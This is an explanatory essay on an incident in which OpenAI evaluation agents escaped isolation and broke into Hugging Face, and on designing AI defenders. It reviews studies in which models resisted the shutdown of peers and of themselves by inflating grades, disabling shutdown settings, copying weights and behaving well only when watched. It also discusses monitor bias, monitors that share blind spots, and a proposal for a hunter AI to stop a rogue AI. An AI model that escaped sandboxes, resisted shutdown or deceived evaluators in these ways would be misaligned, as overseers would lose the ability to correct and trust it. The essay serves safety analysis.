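Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with hosted models, which run on their developers' servers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Both noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* name the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, so the log, which contained stolen credentials, never left the company.

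Hugging Face explained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". This is partly a limit of any filter. If responders and attackers submit the same malicious file with the same question, *r* in the formula above is 1, and even a more intelligent filter could not tell them apart without information from outside the request, such as who holds the account.

However, a responder usually wants to know what a piece of code did, while an attacker wants code that will work on the next target. A filter could therefore allow explanations and still refuse to write new attacks. According to noze, the safeguards in this case treated analysing an attack as if it were launching one. That is a poor specification because it forbids attack material, although the danger lies mostly in what the model does with it.

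### What a defender's model should be allowed to do

A better specification would state which tasks the model may perform and for whom. The one below goes from reading evidence to acting on it, with stricter conditions as the possible harm increases.

| Task | What the model may do | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Explain captured code | Read it and describe its effects, without running it | Verified security staff |
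| Decode disguised data | Recover the contents of the victim's own records | Verified staff of the victim or a firm it has hired |
| List stolen credentials | Identify them and their owners, without logging in with them | The same staff |
| Check a repair | Repeat the attack on an isolated copy of the victim's system | Named staff, with a second person's approval |
| Contain the intruder | Request an action from a short approved list, inside the victim's network | The people responsible for that network |
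| Enter an outside computer | Nothing by default | Nobody without the owner's consent or legal authority |

The fourth task is the hardest to settle. A responder may have to repeat the attack to find out whether a repair works, but a model that can repeat it has a working attack. Isolation is therefore very important, but the agents in this incident had just escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

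Providers would have to verify responders before an emergency. They should grant permission to specific accounts rather than rely on a statement in the request, since an attacker could also claim to be a responder. But intruders steal accounts, and this one took credentials for many of Hugging Face's services. A responder's special access should therefore be kept separate from the network it protects, or an intruder who breaches the network may get that access too.

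OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders wider use of its models, but only after the intrusion. SANS argues that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model that responders have already tested. Hugging Face likewise advises organisations to have a capable model ready on their own computers. This is good advice for a company that owns suitable hardware, but a small firm may have to rely on a hosted model or a specialist contractor, so the wording of providers' safeguards will matter more to it.

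### The case for keeping the safeguards

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that responders cannot have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. He argued that attackers ignore such restrictions and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders the same capabilities. Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, similarly complained in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that the attacking agent had no restrictions while the investigators did.

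Barr's description is accurate, but the reason for the imbalance weakens the argument against safeguards. On July 16 Hugging Face supposed that the intruder was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. In fact, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its own models to measure what they could do. When OpenAI later tested a model on the same evaluation, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use could cut how often it tried to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

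That result is good evidence for keeping safeguards on a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence for filters on what users may submit, which obstructed Hugging Face. The better argument for those filters is that attackers use hosted models. Anthropic found that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, its coding agent, into trying to break into about thirty organisations. The safeguards did not stop the group from succeeding in a few cases, but Anthropic could ban the accounts as it identified them and warn the victims. No developer can do that for a model running on an attacker's own machine.

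Removing the filters for everyone would therefore help many attackers, when verified access could solve the problem for defenders. Hugging Face did not ask for the filters to be removed, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", even though its business is distributing open ones.

### What OpenAI missed and changed

OpenAI had warnings before Hugging Face did. In late May an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in ways they should not have. On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on July 4, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service, so they took it offline and repaired it. The leaders of that response did not realize how significant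 the agents' communications were, and the evaluations resumed on July 7.

The June alert was correct, and its reviewers identified the right source. They then mistakenly treated knowing the source as a reason to let the activity continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing when in doubt should make this mistake less likely. An engineer could still write "known evaluation" in the log and move on, so the rule should specify that knowing the source is not enough reason to let the activity continue.

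OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible but probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI had made them better at finding such behaviour after studying this incident.

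OpenAI is also defining which behaviours require escalation, who may stop a run and who must approve restarting it. Its technical report describes tools under development that would let responders halt evaluations by task or type of agent. The company is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responded to an alert. This is a good use of automation because a false alarm would usually only delay a test, and OpenAI owns everything the system would stop.

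OpenAI owned the models but still did not find them easy to shut down. The alert that finally led it to the agents came on July 19. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models behind most of the intrusion, but on July 29 they found another version with a little traffic and shut it down. If a developer can overlook a running copy of its own model for several days, an outsider has little chance of being sure that it has stopped every copy.

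### Whose machines would a counterstrike have hit?

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, didn't know either. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask, as a customer, whether its data was affected. Willison, working from a talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to July 16.

On July 20, OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered, almost by accident, that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had identified. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on July 21.

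Suppose that Hugging Face had run a defender that automatically attacked the machines the intrusion came from. It would have had several to choose from:

| Apparent source | Whose it was | Likely result of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| An outside test environment from which the agents reached Hugging Face | A customer of the cloud company Modal | Damage to another victim and the loss of evidence |
| An account used to store data and attack files | Someone whose credentials had leaked | The owner loses access or files |
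| Public web tools that relayed information | The companies that run them | Disruption for unrelated users |
| Servers inside Hugging Face that the agents controlled | Hugging Face | An outage of its own service |
| The evaluation machines | OpenAI | Perhaps an end to the attack, if the defender had found them |

The first was the most likely target because the agents used that environment as their base. Modal confirmed that the agents had compromised only one customer's application, not its platform. The customer had secured the application poorly, but that would hardly justify a stranger destroying it. The Mantis counterstrike would have run the same risk of hitting another victim.

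Attacking the base would also have hurt the investigation. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's account of recovering some of the agents' logs from the base during a "counter-intervention". The reconstruction of the attack was based on those logs. If Hugging Face collected them without the customer's permission, it too acted on someone else's machine, though copying records does much less harm than disabling a computer. Wiping the machine would probably have stopped the agents only briefly, because they repeatedly rebuilt their tools in new environments and switched channels when something blocked them.

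Even a defender that had noticed the name of OpenAI's server could not have concluded much from it, because an outside attacker might have hacked OpenAI and used its machines, as the agents had used Modal's customer. OpenAI found that some of the agents had recognised the activity as unethical and declined to take part, so disabling everything that ran the same model would have stopped those agents too.

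The intruder's conduct also gave little reason for a destructive response. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud service in a trial mode, which tests a command without carrying it out. The responders could not have counted on this during the attack, and the agents did steal credentials and private data. But cutting off access was enough to protect Hugging Face whether or not the intruder meant to destroy anything.

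Schneier thought the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. An automatic counterstrike would make such a crisis more likely, because it could damage a foreign laboratory before anyone knew whether the intrusion was a deliberate attack, a failed test or the work of someone who had hacked the laboratory. Two cooperative American companies took four days after the disclosure to establish which it was. Rival governments would probably need longer and trust each other's explanations less.

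Staying inside its own network did have a drawback. After Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, the agents turned back to OpenAI's systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster before OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on July 19. A counterstrike on Modal's customer would not have prevented that. Sharing evidence sooner might have prevented it, if Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server when OpenAI first made contact and had asked about it then. A defender could usefully automate that step by finding the likely owners of suspicious machines and drafting a warning to each, for a person to check and send.

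## Experiments in which models were told to shut down other models

Some of OpenAI's agents declined to take part in the Hugging Face intrusion. A defender built on a similar model might also refuse an order, including an order to shut down another model, or might secretly protect its target. Researchers use the term "peer-preservation" for a model acting against its instructions to prevent another model's shutdown.

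*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports this behaviour in all eight models tested. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

### Six scenarios at a fictional company

In each scenario, the model under test works as an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain. It gets an ordinary office task that, if done properly, leads to the shutdown or deletion of a second agent, its peer. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the six scenarios in detail. Two of them involve a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Deleting every copy of the weights destroys the model.

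| Scenario | The model's task | What counts as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial report | Grade the peer's yearly results, which deserve a failing grade | Inflating the grade |
| Evaluation | Score the peer's answers against a pass mark that it misses | Inflating the score |
| Evaluation with access to settings | The same, but the model can reach the setting that controls shutdown | Disabling the shutdown |
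| Evaluation with and without monitoring | Score the peer and shut it down if it fails | Complying more often when told that people are watching |
| Moving files | Move recent files off a server that is about to close; the peer's weights are too old to qualify | Saving the weights anyway |
| Deleting files | Clear the server, which holds the peer's weights | Copying the weights elsewhere |

The model learns about its peer from a summary in its memory, which describes 47 rounds of games that test cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and gives a trust score out of 10. The score is 9.5 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for one with a mixed record and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. The instructions don't ask the model to protect the peer, but they do tell it to read its memory, which contains little besides the peer's record. This makes the relationship more prominent than it would be in most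 real work.

A model might give a generous grade just because it grades badly. To allow for this, the researchers also ran the grading tasks without any mention of shutdown and subtracted the result:

protective inflation = share of scores inflated with shutdown at stake − share inflated without it

If a model inflated 60% of scores when a shutdown depended on them and 20% when nothing depended on them, its inflation rate would be the difference, 40 percentage points. The rates for disabling a shutdown and copying weights are shares of all runs, with no baseline subtracted.

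The scenarios only partly resemble a defender's job. The model is told to carry out the shutdown itself in just one of them, the evaluation with and without monitoring. In all six, the peer has performed badly or is stored on the wrong server, but it isn't attacking anyone. The most dangerous peer appears in a variant where it produces pretend harmful content, which the researchers defined as anything associated with the colour red. A model might be more willing to stop a peer that was stealing data, so the experiments may overstate the problem for defenders.

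### How often the models protected their peers

The highest rates reached 99%. All the models protected peers to some degree, even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative peers more.

The rates varied widely. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported some of these rates from the first version of the paper, which covered seven models and did not yet include Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7% of runs. Gemini 3 Pro showed all four kinds of behaviour (inflating scores, disabling shutdown, complying only when watched and copying weights) and copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of runs. These figures are extremes, so they are weak evidence of what a typical model would do.

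Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly when a task would lead to a peer's shutdown. It called such tasks unethical, argued that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of them. A defender that did this would be unreliable, but its operators would know that the target was still running.

The researchers also tried the two file scenarios with software that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. In one run that the follow-up prints in full, the model told the user in its closing report that it had saved the peer because of their high trust score. The model disobeyed but didn't hide it, and a count of copied weights doesn't distinguish this run from one in which the model lied.

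Some models also resisted their own shutdown more often when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs on average when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% when it did not. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found larger effects in an experiment with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Each model faced a shutdown decision in three conditions: evaluating itself with no peer, evaluating itself with a peer present, and evaluating the peer. Adding a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%.

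Yang sorted the four models into three profiles, which he called strategic override (working around the decision), normative refusal (refusing on principle) and full compliance. The third profile suggests that a company could find a suitable model by testing several. But compliance in one experiment doesn't guarantee it in another, because Potter and colleagues found some protective behaviour in every model they tried.

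Researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford told agents to oversee another system and shut it down if necessary, a task closer to a defender's job. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian news item that relies on the German newspaper Bild.

### Repeating the experiments

A later replication of the core experiments tested five of the eight models. Models again protected their peers, and protected cooperative ones more, but the size of the effect replicated less well than its direction. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. Those for Gemini 3 Flash, which had produced the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20 points.

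Potter and colleagues then reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original set-up and also got results that differed from their published ones, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime. A company that builds a defender on a hosted model therefore can't rely on a published rate, and its own test results may also go out of date without warning.

The replication's most useful addition was to replace the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested did not protect the human significantly more or less than the AI. This is good evidence against the models being loyal specifically to other AIs. But they distorted the results in both cases, which is a problem for anyone who needs an accurate evaluation.

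Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected peers less than smaller models did, although the decline was uneven between 2 billion and 397 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). The smallest model often didn't read its memory, so it never learned about the peer. Adding a reminder raised the share of runs in which it read the memory from about 46% to 99%. Five sizes of one family are weak evidence for a general trend, and the highest rates of peer protection in the original study came from leading commercial models.

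Giving a model more time to reason had no consistent effect either. Protection increased with reasoning effort in Gemini 3 Flash and decreased in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

The replication also tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three stages of its training. The rates for the four behaviours added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1, so the later training hardly changed the overall level. But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of complying only when watched rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A test for copied weights alone would have shown a large improvement. If the same thing happens in larger models, a defender's developers will need to test for several kinds of protection at once.

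### What might explain it

The experiments measure the models' behaviour, which could have several different causes. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), Potter wrote on X that "we never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation" and that the name "peer-preservation" describes an outcome. This is consistent with the team's conclusion, quoted by Fortune (2026), that peer-preservation is "a real and measurable phenomenon".

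In the peer experiments, protecting the peer meant failing at the assigned task, so eagerness to finish a task does not explain the behavior. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by contrast, describes more than 100,000 trials in which some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around their own shutdown to complete a simple task. Kahn reported that Google DeepMind similarly found that models hardly ever schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer research, said her team's prompts did not stress the goal.

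The default prompt did push the models in another way, by stating that they could not ask for clarification and did not need permission. A model with doubts about a shutdown therefore had no easy way to raise them with a person, and some models might otherwise have asked a question. The follow-up includes a version of the prompt without this text.

Role-play is a more plausible explanation. Models learn from human writing, in which people usually stand by partners who have treated them well, and the scenarios read like the start of such a story. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect models trained on human data to protect one another. Role-play would explain why the trust score matters and why Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Gemini were shut down. But the behaviour also occurred in the ordinary agent software, where much less of the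 setting was artificial, and a defender that spares its target because it is role-playing still fails to disable it.

Another possibility is that the models recognised a test. Critics made this point to Axios, and Anthropic has found that its models can tell when someone is testing them. The best evidence comes from the runs with real agent software. In 16 of them, agents inspected the supposed weights closely enough to find that the file was almost all zeros, and two of those agents also found the script that faked its size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour, but 16 runs are too few to support a firm conclusion. Recognition could make the measured rates either too high or too low, because a model that suspects a test might play along with the scenario or might behave unusually well.

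Safety training may have taught some models too broad an idea of harm, so that they treat deleting a model somewhat like injuring a person. Claude Haiku 4.5's open objections fit this explanation well, as does the finding that models protected human employees about as much as AI peers. In another experiment in the follow-up, the model had room to save either its peer's weights or a human partner's important files, but not both. In some runs it moved other company files to make room for both. That looks more like reluctance to let anyone lose something than loyalty to AI. The explanation fits the models' secret behaviour less well, because safety training normally teaches honesty too.

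The last explanation is that some models actually have a goal of preserving other models. In almost all of Kimi K2.5's misaligned runs in the replication, the model wrote that it saw the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead. This makes simple confusion unlikely. But a model's written reasoning may not reveal the true cause of its behaviour, and a model playing the role of a loyal colleague would write much the same thing. Reasoning effort also had an inconsistent effect, which is some evidence against a single stable goal shared by all these models.

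Over-general harm avoidance probably explains the refusals, and role-play probably contributes to the secret protection. There is no strong evidence yet that the models have a genuine goal of protecting their peers, but the experiments cannot rule it out. A company testing its own defender could narrow the possibilities with a control from the follow-up. The control replaces the peer's weights with a large customer database that the company says it no longer needs. A model that rescues both equally often is being cautious about deleting files, while one that rescues only the weights is protecting its peer.

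### Collusion, bias, refusal and honest error

A defender that fails to stop a hostile target may have failed for one of several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | What the defender does | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Works with the target against the people in charge | The two exchange messages or follow a common plan | Prevent contact between them and have a third party check |
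| Bias | Judges this target more leniently than an equally suspicious one | The verdict changes when only the target's identity or the framing changes | Hide the identity and judge in a fresh session |
| Open refusal | States that it will not act | It tells the operator | Pass the case to a person or another program |
| Honest error | Misses or misreads the evidence | It misses equally difficult cases whoever the target is | Better evidence and better detection |

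The secret protection that Potter and colleagues observed has some of the same effects as collusion, but it is not collusion in the strict sense because the peer, which was only a file and a record of past games, took no part. Agents do sometimes cooperate in ways that nobody asked for. *AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, 2026) reported that the research organisation METR had documented cases in which agents gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit a group. These findings don't show a defender colluding with its target, but they make such collusion less far-fetched.

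There is better evidence for bias, which doesn't require any intention to deceive. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge an action more leniently when they have just taken it themselves. They asked models to judge the same action, such as changing a program or sending an email, either in a new conversation, where it was presented as a user's submission, or straight after the model's own work.

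Across ten models, the follow-up question tended to produce more lenient verdicts, although not for every model in every setting. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code that it had written after reading planted instructions. In a test of whether code worked, the model rated a correct change above a faulty one about 99% of the time when it judged in a new conversation, but only 89% when it judged its work in the same reply. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document. More reasoning did not reliably help.

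The bias was much weaker when the model judged another model's work. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation. A defender that reads a target's records in a fresh session should therefore avoid most of this bias, even if both run on the same model. The risk is greater when a defender reviews its own decisions. For example, a defender that has just isolated a hospital's server is poorly placed to judge, in the same conversation, whether that was a mistake.

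Khullar and colleagues also warn that developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by other models, where the bias tends to disappear. This makes the monitor look more reliable than it will be in use.

Earlier studies had found that models acting as judges prefer their own answers even when those answers are wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that cannot solve a problem is also likely to judge answers to it badly, so honest error can easily be mistaken for bias. They therefore compared how often a judge favoured its own wrong answer with how often it favoured another model's wrong answer to the same question.

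In reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured favouritism, and about half of the results lost statistical significance after the correction. Some bias remained, especially in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own wrong answers on a mathematics test fell from 54% to a still substantial 20%. The models in the study are fairly old, but the method applies to any judge.

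The same comparison would be useful for defenders. Suppose a defender misses 30% of hostile sessions run by its own model and 27% of equally difficult sessions run by other models. Bias could then explain only 3 percentage points of the 30% miss rate. Replacing the model to remove its bias would do little good, because nearly all the misses come from weak detection.

Some newer models do seem to treat their own family differently. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied whether five models behaved as if they cared about the welfare of other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family than for others. Opus 4.8 was also more considerate when the other model expressed more distress, which is worrying because a hostile agent could express distress too. The researchers could not establish that concern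 for the other model caused the behaviour, and helping a struggling agent is very different from refusing to disable a dangerous one.

### When two monitors have the same blind spots

A natural response to all these failures is to add a second monitor and act if either raises an alarm. This helps less when both monitors miss the same cases.

Suppose that each monitor misses 10% of hostile sessions. If their misses are independent, both miss a session 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the formula has a second term. Write *m* for the share that each monitor misses and *c* for the correlation between their misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical:

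share missed by both = *m*² + *c* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both monitors miss a session is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second monitor then misses more than half of the sessions that the first missed.

| Correlation between misses | Share missed by both | Missed out of 1,000 hostile sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | About 33 |
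| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | About 78 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

A correlation of 0.5 can be pictured as two monitors that always give the same verdict in half of all cases and err independently in the other half. If each monitor misses 10%, the first half contributes 0.5 × 10% = 5% to the rate at which both miss, and the second contributes 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%, for a total of 5.5%. Adding more copies of one model soon stops helping. If a third monitor of the same kind shared the same half, all three would still miss just over 5%, whereas three independent monitors would all miss only 0.1%.

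The 0.5 is an assumption. Operators would have to measure the figure for their own monitors, which they could do by planting hostile sessions and counting how many get past both monitors. With 1,000 planted sessions, the difference between 10 and 55 joint misses would be obvious. With 100, the expected counts would be 1 versus 5 or 6, and random variation could easily hide the difference.

### Using different models

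A weaker monitor can be the better addition if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that the second monitor misses 20% of hostile sessions but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first monitor's. The general version of the formula gives:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.032

The pair misses 3.2%, while the two individually better monitors, which share blind spots, together miss 5.5%. An operator who chose the second monitor only by its individual score would end up with the worse pair.

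Using monitors from different developers should make their errors less correlated, but perhaps not by much, because developers train their models on similar text and often with similar methods. Giving the monitors different evidence may help more. One could read the target's reasoning while another checks network traffic, so text that misleads the first never reaches the second. The Patriot batteries that mistook an F/A-18 for a missile in 2003 had separate radars but shared a source of error, so their agreement was weak evidence that the target was a missile.

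Using a defender from a different model family than its target would also avoid any bias it may have towards its own family. This might not solve peer-preservation, because a model that protects human employees as much as AI agents is unlikely to treat targets very differently depending on who developed them.

Diversity also increases false alarms. In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, ten of them hostile, suppose each monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. Two independent monitors would together raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.5, they would raise about 1,500, because many would overlap. The independent pair would catch roughly one extra hostile session every two days but raise 500 more false alarms a day. That is worthwhile if an alarm leads to a short pause, but not if it leads to deletion. In an outbreak with thousands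 of hostile sessions, the extra detections would easily justify the extra false alarms.

### Letting simple code carry out the shutdown

The models in Potter's experiments could protect their peers partly because they could change settings, move files or decide whether to run the shutdown command. The split suggested earlier for network defenders would remove most of these opportunities. The model would examine the evidence and give a verdict, and a much simpler program would carry out any shutdown the verdict required.

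| Behaviour | What separate shutdown code changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating scores | Nothing | The model can still give a false verdict |
| Disabling the shutdown | The model cannot do it if it has no access to the program or its settings | Somebody may set the permissions wrongly |
| Complying only when watched | The model cannot skip the shutdown after giving its verdict | It can still give a softer verdict when it thinks nobody is watching |
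| Copying weights | The model cannot do it without tools for moving files | Another agent with those tools might |
| Refusing openly | The program can respond to a missing verdict | People must decide in advance what the response should be |

If the defender gives no verdict, a sensible default would be to pause the target and call a person. This also covers cases where the defender has crashed or an attacker has disabled it. People entitled to switch off the defender would need a separate control that the defender cannot reach.

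Written instructions are a useful addition to other safeguards but a poor substitute for them. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The system prompt is the standing text in which operators usually put their rules, and a defender's rules would normally go there too.

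False verdicts are the hardest part to fix. Operators can limit the damage by letting the program act on some facts without asking a model. If an agent uses a planted fake credential, for example, the program can pause it immediately, regardless of any sympathy the defender has for it. Other cases need judgement, such as deciding whether an unusual transfer of data is theft or a backup. In these cases, operators could hide the target's name and history from the defender, since the models protected peers more when they had a record of cooperation. However, the history may be useful evidence, because an agent that has made the same transfer every night for a year is probably doing a backup. One solution is to show the defender what the target has done but leave out how well the two have cooperated.

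Simple code would also carry out a wrong verdict. A model's objection to a shutdown can be useful, because the model may have detected that the target is harmless. The program should therefore record any objections and pass them to a person while the target is paused, and it should not be able to delete anything based on one model's judgment alone.

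## Proposals for a hunter/killer AI

Separate shutdown code works only on machines where a defender's operator has installed it. A rogue AI that had copied itself around the world would also be running on many machines without it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, considered sending a second AI after the rogue one. He presents the paper as a preliminary look at the problem.

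In Vermeer's scenario, the rogue AI has spread across the world or soon will, and officials have concluded that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger to people and to the US government. It has become part of important systems and can survive without people maintaining it. In Joshua Keating's January 2026 Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI*, Vermeer called an extinction-level catastrophe improbable but thought loss of control was likely enough to prepare for.

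Vermeer looked only at measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take quickly by itself. That excluded local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he would prefer whenever they were enough. Three options remained: AI tools, a shutdown of the internet, and nuclear explosions in space whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and other nuclear powers might retaliate if their territory was affected. An internet shutdown would slow the rogue AI's spread but wouldn't remove the AI. Vermeer thought AI tools were more likely to work than the other two options, but called them "highly speculative".

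### Digital vermin and hunters

One of the AI tools is "digital vermin", which Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist. Vermin would spread from machine to machine, modify themselves to suit each one, and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Vermeer compares them to programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, except that the vermin's calculations would be useless. The other tool, a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI on the machines it had reached and remove it.

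Vermin might not need to recognise the rogue AI, since they could occupy whatever computing power they found. But they would also slow down everything else on the machine, which could include a hospital's records system. A hunter could leave harmless software alone, provided it could tell that software from the rogue AI.

Vermeer classes both vermin and hunter/killer AI as "tool AI", meaning narrow models whose agency people have removed or restricted. Neither fits that definition well, because vermin have to rewrite themselves to survive and a hunter may need to be as independent as its target. Calling them tools takes for granted that people can control them, which their designers would have to prove.

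Keating compares the idea to the cane toads that Australia imported in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads had little effect on the beetles and killed many other species. Welchia, the worm released to remove the Blaster worm, is a closer precedent, and it was far simpler than anything Vermeer describes.

### The conflict between capability and control

Vermeer's central argument about the hunter can be set out in steps:

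1. The hunter must be good enough at hacking to enter machines and keep running there.
2. It must be capable enough to disrupt, contain or remove an adaptable opponent that has a lot of computing power.
3. It must remain under human control or be effectively aligned with humans, meaning that its goals match what people want.
4. Without the rogue AI's independence, it may be unable to compete, and the guardrails that keep it under control limit that independence.
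5. A hunter that can win may therefore be uncontrollable, and a controllable one may lose.

Vermeer considers the hacking skill practical to achieve because a rogue AI with that skill would already exist. That would prove somebody could build such a system, but the US government might not have one ready. The quickest way to get one might be to use another copy of the rogue AI's model, but that copy could have the same fault that made the first one dangerous.

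The hunter would also be breaking into machines that the rogue AI was defending, and Vermeer notes that the rogue AI might have protected them in advance. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace. An advantage for attackers would not clearly help the hunter, because the rogue AI could attack the hunter too.

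The hunter's need for independence depends on its target. If every copy of the rogue AI looked much the same, a fairly simple program could recognise and delete them, as the FBI's command did with PlugX. If the copies kept changing, the hunter would have to make judgements nobody had foreseen. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* suggests that people might lose if they insisted on AIs that only follow simple instructions, such as "shoot that robot", instead of handing the whole war effort to AIs that act at superhuman speed.

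In principle, alignment could resolve the conflict, because a hunter that reliably pursued people's goals could act independently without becoming a danger. But its developers would need very good evidence that it was aligned before releasing it, just after somebody had failed to align or control another AI. That failure might have been due to carelessness, so more careful developers could still succeed. However, the peer-preservation experiments found that a model's behaviour can change with the set-up, and nobody could rehearse a global outbreak realistically, so tests might not predict how the hunter would behave in one.

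Vermeer says only that capability and control may be mutually exclusive. He is right to be cautious, because some controls reduce the hunter's capability much less than others. A limit on how long the hunter runs might reduce it only a little. A ban on entering power-grid controls would give the rogue AI somewhere to hide. Requiring a person to approve every removal could reduce capability the most, since the rogue AI would keep spreading while the hunter waited for approval.

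### Whether more computing power would help

Vermeer's own reply to the argument is that the hunter could have much more computing power. The rogue AI might have to gather it from many devices, while a government could give the hunter whole data centres. If capability depends on computing power, this might make up for the constraints.

A simple model suggests when it would. Let *s* be the average time the hunter takes to find a copy of the rogue AI, *a* the time people take to approve its removal, and *c* the average time a copy takes to make another. Before the hunter removes it, each copy makes this many new ones:

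new copies per copy = (*s* + *a*) ÷ *c*

The outbreak shrinks if the result is below 1. Suppose that a copy makes another every six hours, and that ten times the computing power makes the search ten times as fast:

| Hunter | Search | Approval | New copies per copy | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computing power | 4 hours | 3 hours | 1.17 | Grows |
| Ten times the computing power | 0.4 hours | 3 hours | 0.57 | Shrinks |
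| Ten times the computing power, slower approval | 0.4 hours | 7 hours | 1.23 | Grows |
| Ordinary computing power, no approval | 4 hours | None | 0.67 | Shrinks |

Extra computing power can therefore make up for the delay caused by some human control, but not if approval alone takes longer than the rogue AI needs to copy itself. Approving whole classes of removals in advance would save time but lead to more mistakes.

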